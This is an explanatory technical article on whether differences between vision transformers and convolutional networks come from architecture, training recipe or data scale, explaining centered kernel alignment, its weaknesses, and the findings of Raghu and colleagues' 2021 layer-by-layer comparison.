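# Vision transformers and convolutional networks: do their representations differ because of architecture, training recipe or data scale?

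## The gap between the two kinds of network and its possible causes

Vision transformers (ViTs) and convolutional networks (CNNs) are the two main families of neural network for recognizing images. Both pass a grid of pixels through a stack of layers and output a prediction such as "dog" or "car". Each layer multiplies and adds numbers using adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on many labelled images and correcting its errors. CNNs date back to the 1980s and dominated the field from 2012. ViTs arrived in 2020 as a nearly unchanged copy of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. With enough training data, they soon equalled or beat CNNs at classifying images.

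ViTs and CNNs can be equally accurate and still work differently. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the two families layer by layer and found marked differences. These may come from architecture, since ViTs use self-attention where CNNs use convolution. But the two usually also differ in how long they train, how many images they train on, how those images are distorted, and many smaller design choices. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) redesigned a CNN to resemble a transformer, but without attention. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, was competitive with transformers in accuracy. A gap between ViTs and CNNs might therefore have little to do with attention.

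### Convolution and self-attention

A convolution layer computes each of its outputs from a small window of its input. In ResNet-50, a standard CNN with 50 layers, the typical window is 3 × 3 positions. At position p the layer takes the nine input vectors around p, multiplies each by a weight matrix and adds the results:

y(p) = Σ W(d) · x(p + d), summed over the nine offsets d

A convolution's weights depend only on the offset d. They are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge at the top left also responds to one at the bottom right. After training, they are also the same for every image. Convolution thus builds in the assumptions that nearby positions belong together (locality) and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs (shared filters). Information from the far side of the image arrives only after many layers, because each layer combines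 positions within a single window.

A ViT first cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. From each token the self-attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, using three learned matrices. It then mixes the values:

a(p, r) = exp(q(p)·k(r)/√m) / Σ exp(q(p)·k(s)/√m), summed over all tokens s

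y(p) = Σ a(p, r) · v(r), summed over all tokens r

Here m is the length of the query vector. The mixing weights a(p, r) sum to one, so the output at p is a weighted average over the whole image, and the weights change with the image's content. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The formula doesn't favour neighbouring tokens or even mark which tokens are neighbours, so a ViT adds a position vector to each token and has to learn from data how much nearness matters.

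Attention and convolution differ in reach and in the source of their mixing weights, but either difference can occur without the other. The Swin transformer, a ViT variant, confines attention to local windows but still computes its weights from the input. A convolution with a very large filter reaches far with fixed weights. Liu and colleagues point out that depthwise convolution, which filters each channel of the input separately, resembles the weighted sum in attention, because both mix information across positions but not across channels. A "token mixer" is whichever operation a network uses to move information between positions.

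### Centered kernel alignment

A layer's representation is a table of numbers, with one row for each image and one column for each of the layer's neurons. Two such tables are hard to compare directly because they may differ in width and a neuron in one network has no particular counterpart in the other. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) instead compared the similarities between images in one layer with those in the other. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), has become the usual tool.

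The computation starts by forming a Gram matrix for each layer, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry K(i, j) is the dot product of images i and j, and so records how similar the layer makes them. Centering then removes each neuron's average over the images. In matrix terms K′ = HKH and L′ = HLH, where H is the identity matrix minus 1/n in every entry. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies matching entries of the two centered matrices and adds them up:

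HSIC(K, L) = Σ K′(i, j) · L′(i, j) / (n − 1)²

Normalization makes the overall scale of either layer irrelevant and puts the score between 0 and 1:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

A small example uses four images and two made-up networks with two neurons each. The first neuron codes the object and the second codes the background.

| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
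| Dog on grass | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Dog on sand | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Car on grass | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Car on sand | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

Every column averages zero, so centering changes nothing. The first row of A's Gram matrix is 5, 3, −3, −5, and B's is 5, −3, 3, −5. Multiplying entry by entry gives 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32. The other three rows also give 32 each, for a total of 128. A against itself gives 272, and so does B. The factor (n − 1)² cancels, so CKA is 128/272, or 0.47. Both networks carry the same two features, but A separates objects more strongly and B separates backgrounds more strongly, and this difference alone lowers CKA from 1 to 0.47. Swapping A's two neurons leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, so the CKA between A and the swapped copy is 1.

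CKA is designed to ignore rotations of the representation, reorderings of neurons and changes of overall scale, but to respond when one direction stretches relative to another. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change gives the same score to any two full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as there are images, which makes it useless for layers that wide. They also tested similarity measures on ten CNNs that were identical except for their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best of the older canonical correlation methods 15.1%.

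### What CKA cannot show

Weighting by variance is a strength of CKA, but it can also hide differences between networks. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA is a sum over pairs of principal components (the directions along which a representation varies, ranked by how much), with each pair weighted by the variance of both components. A few high-variance components can therefore largely determine the score. Suppose two networks both encode the object with a standard deviation of 10. One also encodes the background with a standard deviation of 1, while the other encodes a property unrelated to either, also with a standard deviation of 1. Their linear CKA is 0.9999, although they share only the object.

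Similarly, in trained networks, CKA can stay high after a representation has lost much of its usable information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the weakest. They had to delete 97% of the components before CKA registered a larger change than a new random seed produces. By then the accuracy of a simple classifier reading from that layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar test on ResNet-18, a vision model, and puts the threshold for CKA at 99%.

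Low CKA can mislead just as badly. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a representation, held a fraction ρ of the images in place and moved all the others together in one direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered copy tends to

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the fixed images' mean) / (mean squared length of all images) × √D

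where D estimates how many directions the representation effectively uses. The theorem covers the case of a single outlier, for which ρ/(1 − ρ) is about 1/n. If network A above processed 10,000 images, 2,500 of each kind, then moving one of them far enough would drive its CKA with the unaltered original to about 0.0001, with 9,999 images exactly where they were. On real activations a single image had to move a very long way to do this damage. Shifting a whole class did it quickly, even though one linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) confirms the weakness with a milder disturbance: perturbing 2% of the points can bring CKA to near zero.

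Duplicating neurons has the same kind of effect. Replacing A's background neuron with a hundred copies, each with a hundredth of the original's outgoing weights, leaves every output of the network unchanged, but CKA between the old layer and the new one is 0.28. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that for suitable pairs of networks computing the same function, CKA tends to zero.

Some of these cases are constructed, and Davari and colleagues concede that they may never arise in many applications. But Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found one in ordinary training. Researchers often display CKA as a heatmap comparing every layer with every other, and in very deep or wide ResNets these heatmaps show large blocks of near-identical layers. Nguyen and colleagues traced the blocks to a small group of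 images that share, for example, a background color. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the blocks in all three of the 164-layer networks they examined. Randomly changing the colors of the training images also largely removed them. A change of training recipe alone can therefore substantially change a CKA heatmap, even when the architecture is fixed.

The heatmaps can also be manipulated deliberately. Davari and colleagues retrained a small CNN to keep its outputs while changing its heatmap into shapes they chose, including a Christmas tree and a carrot. Accuracy started at 85.9% and stayed above 85%. They urge particular caution when the training procedure is "not known, consistent, or controlled", as is the case in most comparisons between downloaded ViTs and CNNs.

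Two technical problems limit how well CKA scores from different papers can be compared. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA approaches 1 when neurons far outnumber images, even for unrelated data. A score from four images and thousands of neurons would therefore be worthless. A debiased version of CKA corrects this. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that CKA variants that differ in kernel, HSIC estimator and scoring give different values on the same data.

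The apparent gap between families also depends on the similarity measure. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) scored 35 vision models with four measures, not including CKA, and computed how far similarity within a family exceeded similarity between families, in units of the spread. The gap was 3.95 for representational similarity analysis, which like CKA compares image-by-image tables, about twice the 2.02 for linear prediction of one layer from another.

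### The effective receptive field

CKA compares whole layers and does not directly measure how much of the image a unit depends on. The theoretical receptive field of a unit contains every pixel that could affect it. Three stacked 3 × 3 convolutions, for example, have a theoretical field of 7 × 7 pixels. Most pixels in a theoretical field have little effect on the unit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective receptive field as the region of pixels with a non-negligible effect. It measures a pixel's effect by the partial derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly.

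To compute the effective receptive field, one runs an image through the network, sets the gradient to 1 at the central unit of the chosen layer and 0 at all the others, and backpropagates to the pixels. The resulting gradient depends on the image, so it needs to be averaged over many images. Raghu and colleagues took absolute values and averaged over channels and 32 images. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) instead discards negative gradients before summing the rest.

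The effective receptive field of a plain convolutional stack is roughly Gaussian because pixels near the centre reach the output unit by more paths than pixels near the edge. Along one dimension, the seven pixels under three stacked convolutions of width 3 reach the central unit by 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. For n layers of width k with equal weights, Luo and colleagues derive a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12). For 100 layers of 3 × 3 filters, the standard deviation is about 8 pixels, while the theoretical receptive field is 201 pixels wide.

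The size of the effective receptive field depends on more than the token mixer. Luo and colleagues found that skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged, shrink the field, while lowering the resolution enlarges it. They also found that it grows during training.

### Four candidate causes

A practitioner might well download a ResNet-50 with its original weights and a ViT pretrained on a much larger dataset. The two models use different token mixers, which is the difference people usually have in mind.

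Other design components differ too. ResNet-50 begins with an overlapping 7 × 7 convolution and pooling, lowers its resolution in stages, and applies an activation function (a simple nonlinear step) after nearly every convolution. The ViT cuts the image into separate patches, keeps one resolution throughout, and uses fewer activation functions. ResNet-50 normalizes its internal values using statistics from a batch of images, while the ViT uses statistics from each token alone. ResNet-50 averages over all positions to make its prediction, while many ViTs predict from an extra "class token".

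The training recipe is another possible cause. Liu and colleagues list several differences between how vision transformers and the original ResNets were trained: 300 passes through the training images instead of 90, a newer optimizer called AdamW, augmentations that blend images or paste pieces of one into another, and regularizers such as randomly skipping layers. Training an unaltered ResNet-50 with a similar recipe raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

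Data scale is the remaining possible cause. The original ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million images. ViTs are often pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which has about 14 million, or on JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of about 300 million.

A difference between these two downloaded models could come from any of the four causes or any combination of them. Raghu and colleagues ruled out unequal data in their main comparisons by training both families on JFT-300M, but the design components still differed along with the token mixer.

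### Crossing architecture with recipe

The standard remedy is to cross the factors by training every combination of architecture and recipe on the same data, which means four combinations for two architectures and two recipes. The numbers below are invented values for shape bias. When an object's shape and texture conflict, shape bias is the percentage of decisions that follow shape, out of those that follow either one.

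| | Older recipe | Newer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 20 | 30 |
| ViT | 25 | 45 |

The main effect of architecture is the ViT's lead averaged across the two recipes, (5 + 15)/2 = 10 points. The main effect of the recipe is its gain averaged across the two architectures, (10 + 20)/2 = 15 points. The interaction is the change in the ViT's lead from one recipe to the other, 15 − 5 = 10 points.

An off-the-shelf comparison of the CNN trained with the older recipe and the ViT trained with the newer one gives a gap of 25 points. This equals the sum of the two main effects, as it would for any numbers in the table, but every other way of dividing 25 between architecture and recipe also fits the observation. Because architecture and recipe interact, the average lead of 10 points is not the actual lead under either recipe, and the size of the architecture's contribution depends on the recipe.

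Because CKA scores pairs of networks, the useful comparison is whether two networks with the same architecture and different recipes are more alike than two with the same recipe and different architectures. Each combination also needs several random seeds, because two runs of the same network never produce identical representations. A difference between families means little unless it exceeds the difference between runs.

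Testing every combination of the four causes at two levels each would take sixteen combinations, not counting repeat runs with different random seeds. Existing studies test only some of these. Wu and colleagues compared supervised and self-supervised versions (trained with and without labels) of both CNNs and ViTs, but only supervised versions of ConvNeXt and Swin. They also used published weights, so they could not control the training recipes.

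Researchers also disagree, often implicitly, about what makes a comparison fair. One approach is to train both networks with the same recipe. This isolates the effect of architecture, but only under that recipe, which researchers developed with one of the two families in mind. For example, the recipe that Liu and colleagues used for ResNet-50 follows those of two transformers, DeiT and Swin. If a recipe suits one network but not the other, it produces a difference that looks like an effect of architecture alone but comes from the interaction between architecture and recipe.

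The other meaning is that each network gets the recipe that works best for it. This rule is sensible for an engineer choosing a model, who would avoid settings known to be bad for it. It is much less useful for explaining why representations differ, because recipe and architecture again change together. The result also depends on how thoroughly the best settings were searched for with each network. The same-recipe comparison is a better starting point for the causal question, provided that someone repeats it with a recipe developed for the other kind of network.

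## The 2021 layer-by-layer comparison of ViTs and ResNets

Raghu and colleagues came much closer to holding the training recipe constant than a comparison of two downloaded models would. Their ViTs and ResNets were both trained on JFT-300M, very likely with the same optimizer and schedule, and their layers still differed visibly. Experiments that change one part of the architecture at a time suggest that skip connections, resolution and readout contribute to the difference, as well as attention.

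### Six networks and their training

Raghu and colleagues compared four ViTs with two ResNets. A ViT's name gives its size and the width of its patches in pixels. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 ("base") have 12 blocks, ViT-L/16 ("large") has 24 and ViT-H/14 ("huge") has 32. Each block contains a self-attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. ResNet50x1 has 50 layers and the usual number of channels, while ResNet152x2 has 152 layers and twice the usual number of channels. The networks were trained on JFT-300M unless Raghu and colleagues state otherwise.

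The selection follows *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the ViT. Raghu and colleagues list no optimizer or schedule, and the two papers share two authors, so the earlier paper's settings very probably apply. The settings for the six networks on JFT-300M are as follows.

| | ViTs | ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam | Adam |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 4,096 |
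| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Linear warmup, linear decay | Linear warmup, linear decay |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 to 0.0008 | 0.0006 to 0.001 |
| Passes through the data | 7 or 14, depending on size | 7, or 14 for one version of ResNet152x2 |
| Normalization | LayerNorm | GroupNorm, with standardized filter weights |
| Resolution | Constant | Lowered in stages |
| Readout | Class token (CLS) | Global average pooling (GAP) |
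| Token mixer | Self-attention | Convolution |

The ResNets use the normalization from *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019), which replaced the usual batch normalization with GroupNorm. GroupNorm computes its statistics over groups of channels within a single image, so neither the ResNets nor the ViTs in this comparison normalize with batch statistics. This removes one difference between an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 and a ViT. The two families still differ in that the ViTs' LayerNorm normalizes each token separately, while GroupNorm pools over positions.

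Unlike the ViT's recipe, BiT's used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained for 40 passes through JFT-300M and cut the learning rate tenfold at four fixed points. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept BiT's normalization but trained their ResNets with the ViT's recipe, which used Adam. To check whether this harmed the ResNets, they pretrained two of them with each optimizer and fine-tuned them on five datasets. ResNet-50 averaged 89.3% with Adam and 88.8% with SGD, and ResNet152x2 averaged 94.0% and 93.7%. On ImageNet alone, ResNet-50 did 0.7 points better with SGD. The shared recipe therefore did little or no harm to the ResNets' accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues don't report training ViTs with BiT's recipe.

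The models are less well matched in size and accuracy. ViT-B/32 and ResNet50x1 took similar amounts of compute to pretrain, 55 and 50 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), but after fine-tuning they reach 80.7% and 77.5% on ImageNet. ViT-H/14 has no counterpart among the ResNets. It took 4,262 exaFLOPs to pretrain, compared with 563 for the ResNet152x2 trained for seven passes over the data.

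### Uniform maps and staged maps

Raghu and colleagues drew a CKA heatmap for each network. They used 10,240 images at a time, for which a full Gram matrix would have about 105 million entries per layer. The minibatch version of CKA, from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), avoids this. It splits the images into batches (here of 1,024), estimates HSIC within each batch, and averages before dividing:

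CKA = mean HSIC(Kᵢ, Lᵢ) / √(mean HSIC(Kᵢ, Kᵢ) · mean HSIC(Lᵢ, Lᵢ)), with means taken over batches i

These scores use an unbiased HSIC estimator, so they avoid the inflation that affects standard CKA when neurons far outnumber images. Nguyen and colleagues note that the estimate converges to the same value whatever the batch size. Raghu and colleagues averaged 20 repetitions and saw no noticeable change with batches of 128 or with only 2,560 images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) likewise found linear CKA stable at 10,000 images.

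The repetitions used new images but the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the maps vary between random seeds. The main evidence that the contrast isn't a fluke is that it appeared in ViTs and ResNets of several sizes.

In the ViTs, similarity was high between nearly all layers, even between those near the input and those near the output, and the heatmap had a fairly even, grid-like texture. The ResNet heatmaps were divided into stages, with much lower similarity between early and late layers.

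Heatmaps comparing the two families also showed similar representations at different depths. Roughly the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled the lowest quarter of the ViT's. The ResNet's upper half resembled about the next third of the ViT, and the last third of the ViT was not very similar to any part of the ResNet. Raghu and colleagues suspect that these last layers mostly work on the class token, which a ResNet lacks. The main text's phrase "the lower half of 60 ResNet layers" probably means that the lower half has 60 layers, because the appendix matches the lowest 60 layers of ResNet-50 to about 25 layers of ViT-B/32. For the largest pair, the lowest 100 layers of the 152-layer ResNet matched the lowest 30 of ViT-H/14.

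These counts include normalization layers and the hidden activations inside MLPs, so 25 "layers" of ViT-B/32 are far fewer than 25 blocks. A ResNet block contains three convolutions, only one of which usually mixes positions, while a ViT block contains one attention layer and a two-layer MLP. It is fair to conclude that the ResNet takes more steps to reach a comparable representation, but the exact ratio means little because it depends on what counts as a layer.

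ViT representations are also only relatively uniform across layers. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) found contiguous phases in the similarity maps of all the ViTs it examined, which differed in scale and training objective. The phases became more distinct with stochastic depth, a regularizer that randomly skips layers during training, so how visible they are depends partly on the training recipe.

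### Stages without convolution

The stages in a ResNet's heatmap might come from convolution or from lowering the resolution several times. The comparison by Raghu and colleagues can't separate these two causes because every ResNet has both and every ViT has neither.

In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) compared a ResNet, a plain ViT, and two transformers that lower their resolution in stages: PiT, which is essentially a ViT with stages, and Swin, which uses local attention windows. They trained all four from scratch for 300 epochs with the same style of augmentation. On CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training images, minibatch CKA showed blocks of similar layers in the ResNet, PiT and Swin, but not in the plain ViT. Park and Kim conclude that multi-stage networks in general have this block structure.

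Removing single layers from trained networks produced a similar pattern. In both ResNet and Swin, the resulting loss of accuracy rose and fell once per stage.

Small datasets can also produce blocks, which Nguyen and colleagues found in networks that are large relative to the training set. But the plain ViT was trained on the same 50,000 images and had none. The most conspicuous contrast in the 2021 heatmaps thus shrinks or vanishes when both networks are hierarchical, even though one still uses attention and the other convolution. Most of that contrast should be attributed to the hierarchical design rather than the token mixer. The converse test would need a convolutional network that keeps one resolution throughout, and neither paper includes a heatmap of one.

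### Skip connections

ViTs and ResNets both use skip connections, which add a layer's input, z, to what the layer computes from it, f(z), so the output is z + f(z). Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio of the lengths of z and f(z), ‖z‖/‖f(z)‖. A high ratio means that the output is mostly the unchanged input.

Suppose z and f(z) are orthogonal, and let r be the ratio of their norms, ‖z‖/‖f(z)‖. The cosine similarity between the layer's input z and its output z + f(z) is then r/√(r² + 1), which is 0.71 for r = 1 and 0.95 for r = 3. When r is high, a representation can stay similar across many layers, which produces a uniform heatmap.

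The ratios were much higher in the ViT than in the ResNet, and they changed abruptly halfway through the ViT. In the first half, the skip connections carried the class token forward almost unchanged while the layers reworked the patch tokens. In the second half, the layers mostly reworked the class token, and the skip connections carried the patch tokens forward with little change.

This is the least well matched of the paper's comparisons. The ViT in the main analysis was a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, not JFT-300M. For ImageNet, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used 300 epochs, a different learning-rate schedule, dropout and three times as much weight decay as for JFT-300M. Raghu and colleagues also found the reversal in ViT-B/32, so it isn't specific to that one network. But training could partly explain why the ratio is higher in ViTs than in ResNets.

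A more direct test was to train new ViTs without any skip connections in one block. The heatmap then split in two at that block, with layers on each side still resembling their neighbours but having very little similarity to layers on the other side. Accuracy fell by about 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. Because the rest of the design stayed the same, the result is good evidence that a ViT needs its skip connections for the uniform pattern.

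ResNets also have skip connections, so their presence alone doesn't explain the difference between the families. One likely reason they matter less in a ResNet is its hierarchy. When resolution and channel count change between stages, the input and output have different shapes, so a skip connection cannot carry the input across unchanged. A ViT keeps the same shape from the first block to the last, so every skip connection can.

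Attention may also contribute. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) cites experiments by Ji and colleagues in which ViTs failed to train without the skip connections around attention. Removing those around MLPs or convolutions did much less harm. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) says that transformers with standard attention appear inherently unstable without skip connections, and proposes a different attention matrix to fix this. The 4% loss in the 2021 experiment is compatible with these findings, because every other block kept its skip connections. If attention depends on skip connections more than convolution does, part of the uniform pattern could be an indirect effect of attention.

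### How far attention reaches

An attention head can attend to any part of the image, and Raghu and colleagues measured how far each head attends by calculating its mean attention distance. They weighted the distance in pixels from each token to each position by the attention the token gives that position, and averaged over 5,000 images. A head that puts 90% of its attention on a patch 16 pixels away and 10% on one 160 pixels away has a mean distance of about 30 pixels. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 224-pixel image has a mean distance of a little under 120 pixels.

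In the lowest layers, some heads attended over short distances and others over long ones, while in the highest layers all heads attended over long distances. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already reported the same mixture in the lowest layers in 2020. However, the larger ViTs did not develop local heads in their early layers when trained only on ImageNet.

Consistent with this, effective receptive fields in early layers were larger in ViTs than in ResNets. The ResNet's field grew gradually with depth, while the ViT's became much more global about halfway through the network. ViT units also remained unusually sensitive to the patch at their own position. Raghu and colleagues found that this central peak was much weaker in the later attention layers when they measured the output before adding the skip connection, so the peak came largely from the skip connections. Measuring before the skip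 connection made little difference for the ResNet.

To test whether long-range attention affects what a network represents, Raghu and colleagues grouped the heads in a ViT's first block from most local to most global and computed CKA between each group's output and the lower layers of a ResNet. Similarity fell steadily as mean attention distance rose, and only the local heads computed features fairly close to early convolutional ones.

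Raghu and colleagues call this an interventional test, but they only selected heads from a trained network, without changing the network itself. The local heads may differ from the global ones in other ways, such as how fine a pattern they detect. The result therefore shows that reach and similarity are correlated, but establishing that reach causes the dissimilarity would require training ViTs with restricted attention and repeating the measurement. Still, this is the paper's most direct evidence about attention itself, and the trend is what one would expect if global mixing produces different features.

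### Spatial information and the readout

Raghu and colleagues asked whether a ViT token in the final block still carries information about its own image patch. They computed CKA between that token and the image patches at every position. For a ResNet, they treated all the channels at one position as a token.

In the ViTs, a token from the interior of the image was most similar to the patch at its own location. Tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. The ResNet's tokens were about equally similar to patches across a broad region. Tokens in its earlier layers were better localized, but still less so than those in the ViTs.

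Coarse resolution alone does not explain this. The late layers of ViT-B/32 were well localized, even though its 32-pixel patches give a 7 × 7 grid of tokens for a 224-pixel image, the same grid size as the last stage of a standard ResNet-50.

The readout, however, mattered a great deal. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT with GAP, the ResNets' readout, instead of the class token, its final tokens were much less localized. The only other change was a lower initial learning rate. This was necessary because, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found, GAP performs badly at the class token's learning rate but about as well as the class token when each has its own.

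This outcome is unsurprising given how each readout distributes the training signal. With GAP, the prediction depends on the mean of all the final tokens, so training pushes each of them to carry information about the class. With a class token, the prediction does not use the final block's outputs at the patch positions, so the loss does not push those outputs to become global, and strong skip connections keep supplying them with local information from earlier layers.

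Linear probes supported this account. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen representations. Raghu and colleagues trained probes on individual tokens, using ten labelled ImageNet images per class. In the upper layers, single tokens from the ResNet and the GAP-trained ViT predicted the class well, but patch tokens from the class-token ViT predicted it poorly. At the last layer of the GAP-trained ViT, one token predicted the class almost as well as the average of all tokens.

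In localization, a ViT with a ResNet's readout behaves much like a ResNet, so a substantial part of the localization gap comes from the readout, not attention. It is hard to say how large that part is because the evidence consists of heatmaps without a summary score. Raghu and colleagues also didn't run the opposite experiment, a ResNet with a class token.

### MLP-Mixer, a network without attention

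If attention were responsible for a ViT's internal structure, a similar network with another token mixer should look different. MLP-Mixer, which Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of the same name, is such a network. It cuts the image into patches, keeps one resolution and uses LayerNorm and skip connections, all like a ViT. In place of attention it has an MLP that runs across positions:

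u(c) = x(c) + W₂ · σ(W₁ · x̂(c)), for each channel c

Here x(c) lists the values of channel c at all the patch positions, x̂(c) is the same list after LayerNorm, and σ is an activation function. Every position can influence every other in a single step, as in attention, but the weights W₁ and W₂ are the same for every image. A second MLP then mixes the channels at each position. The network has none of the locality of an ordinary CNN, but Tolstikhin and colleagues point out that one could describe it as a very special CNN whose channels all share filters as large as the image.

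In a short appendix of preliminary results, Raghu and colleagues report CKA heatmaps for several Mixers. At every model size, the layers fell into two distinct blocks, a small one near the input and a larger one after it. Despite this division, they judged the Mixers more similar overall to ViTs than to ResNets.

The resemblance is therefore partial, but it suggests that a network can develop much of a ViT's structure without computing its mixing weights from the image. Mixer and ViT share several features that ResNet lacks: global reach from the first layer, separate patches, constant resolution and LayerNorm. The experiment cannot show which of these matters. It is also evidence against the readout as an explanation of the heatmaps, since Mixer uses global average pooling, as ResNet does.

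### What data and recipe can explain

The comparison rules out unequal data as a cause of the main contrast between the heatmaps. If the settings in the 2020 paper carried over, it also rules out the optimizer, batch size, weight decay and form of the schedule. Learning rates differed, but mostly with model size. ResNet152x2 used 0.0006, between the 0.0008 of the base ViTs and the 0.0004 of ViT-L/16. Because the rates overlap so much between the two families, they are unlikely to explain a contrast that consistently separates them.

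Data and recipe can still affect the size of the gap. In the crossed design, Raghu and colleagues covered both architectures under one recipe and one large dataset, which shows the effect of architecture in that setting. Their comparison cannot show whether that effect changes with recipe or data, but there are signs that it does. In the larger ViTs, whether early heads attended locally depended on the amount of data, and stochastic depth sharpens the phases in a ViT's heatmap. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) also found that the pattern of similarity between a ViT and a ResNet changes considerably when both train on small datasets.

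When ViTs and ResNets share data and training, the remaining differences are due to architecture, including how each architecture responds to that training recipe. The stages visible in the heatmaps come from hierarchical design, and much of the difference in localization comes from the readout. The strongest evidence for an effect of attention is in the early layers, where global heads compute features unlike those of a ResNet. Even there, the Mixer results don't settle whether the cause is attention or just the ability to combine information from distant parts of the image.

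## ViTs trained on more and on less data

A ViT has to learn any preference for nearby patches. Raghu and colleagues found that large ViTs learn it when trained on JFT-300M but not when trained on ImageNet-1K alone. In this one respect, more data makes a ViT's early layers more like a CNN's. But changes to augmentation or the training task can also produce local attention on much smaller datasets.

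### Local attention in early layers

ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 failed to develop local heads in their early layers when trained on ImageNet-1K. The smaller ViT-B/32 developed them on either dataset, so the amount of data a ViT needs to learn local attention seems to depend on its size.

ViT-B/32 is also about equally accurate with or without JFT-300M, while the two larger networks do much worse without it. Raghu and colleagues take this to suggest that local information in early layers is important for performance. *ViT-P* (2022) similarly concludes that ViTs need large amounts of data to learn local heads, and builds locality into the attention layer instead. Both conclusions are plausible, but they rest on a correlation across three networks and two datasets. A large network that overfits a small dataset might lose accuracy and fail to develop local heads without either causing the other.

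The training recipe also differed between the two datasets. If the ImageNet networks used the settings of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, they made 300 passes through 1.2 million images, or 360 million image views. Seven passes through JFT-300M come to 2.1 billion views, and fourteen to 4.2 billion. The JFT networks therefore trained about six to twelve times as long, with different regularization and 250 times as many distinct images, so the effects of these factors cannot be separated in this comparison.

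*ExpPoint-MAE* (2023) found a similar pattern in transformers that process 3D point clouds. After pretraining on ShapeNet, a collection of 3D shapes, every head in the first two layers attended globally. Adding a second collection, CC3D, left only the first layer entirely global.

*ConViT* (2021) found that ordinary attention layers became more local during training. It also introduced layers that begin training as convolutions and can then shift their attention from position to content. Of these, the first and last layers became much less local, while the layers between them, especially the second, stayed more local. Training thus moved both designs towards a mixture of local and global attention.

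The training objective matters too. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared ViTs trained with labels, with captions and with several label-free methods. Most had only global attention heads in their last layers, but MAE and BEiT, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, kept a wide range of attention distances there.

Even ViTs trained on JFT-300M have only a limited resemblance to convolutional networks. Their local heads still compute mixing weights from the image, and other heads in the same layer attend across the whole image. These ViTs also keep their uniform similarity maps and strong skip connections. More data removes one difference in the early layers but leaves most of the differences that Raghu and colleagues described.

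### Upper layers need more data

Raghu and colleagues also trained ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 on fractions of JFT-300M. They used CKA to compare each block with the same block in a network of the same architecture trained on the full dataset. With 3% of the images, the lower blocks closely resembled those of the full-data network. The higher blocks needed far more data to reach the same similarity, especially in the larger ViT-L/16.

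This doesn't conflict with the missing local heads, because 3% of JFT-300M is about 9 million images, more than seven times as many as ImageNet-1K has. The subsets were too large to show whether the early layers would change with less data.

High similarity in the lowest layers is also fairly easy to achieve. Sharon and Dar (2024) note in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* that Kornblith and colleagues found a CKA slightly above 0.8 between the first layer of a trained CNN and the same layer before training. An early layer is still close to the image, so two versions of it can be similar regardless of what they learned from the data. In the upper layers, even two models trained on the full dataset would have a similarity below 1, so the rise in similarity with subset size is more informative than any single score.

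Fine-tuning results give some support to the idea that early layers learn general features. When Raghu and colleagues fine-tuned JFT-trained ViTs on other datasets, the first four or five layers changed little at any model size. The representations changed more on satellite and medical images than on ordinary photographs.

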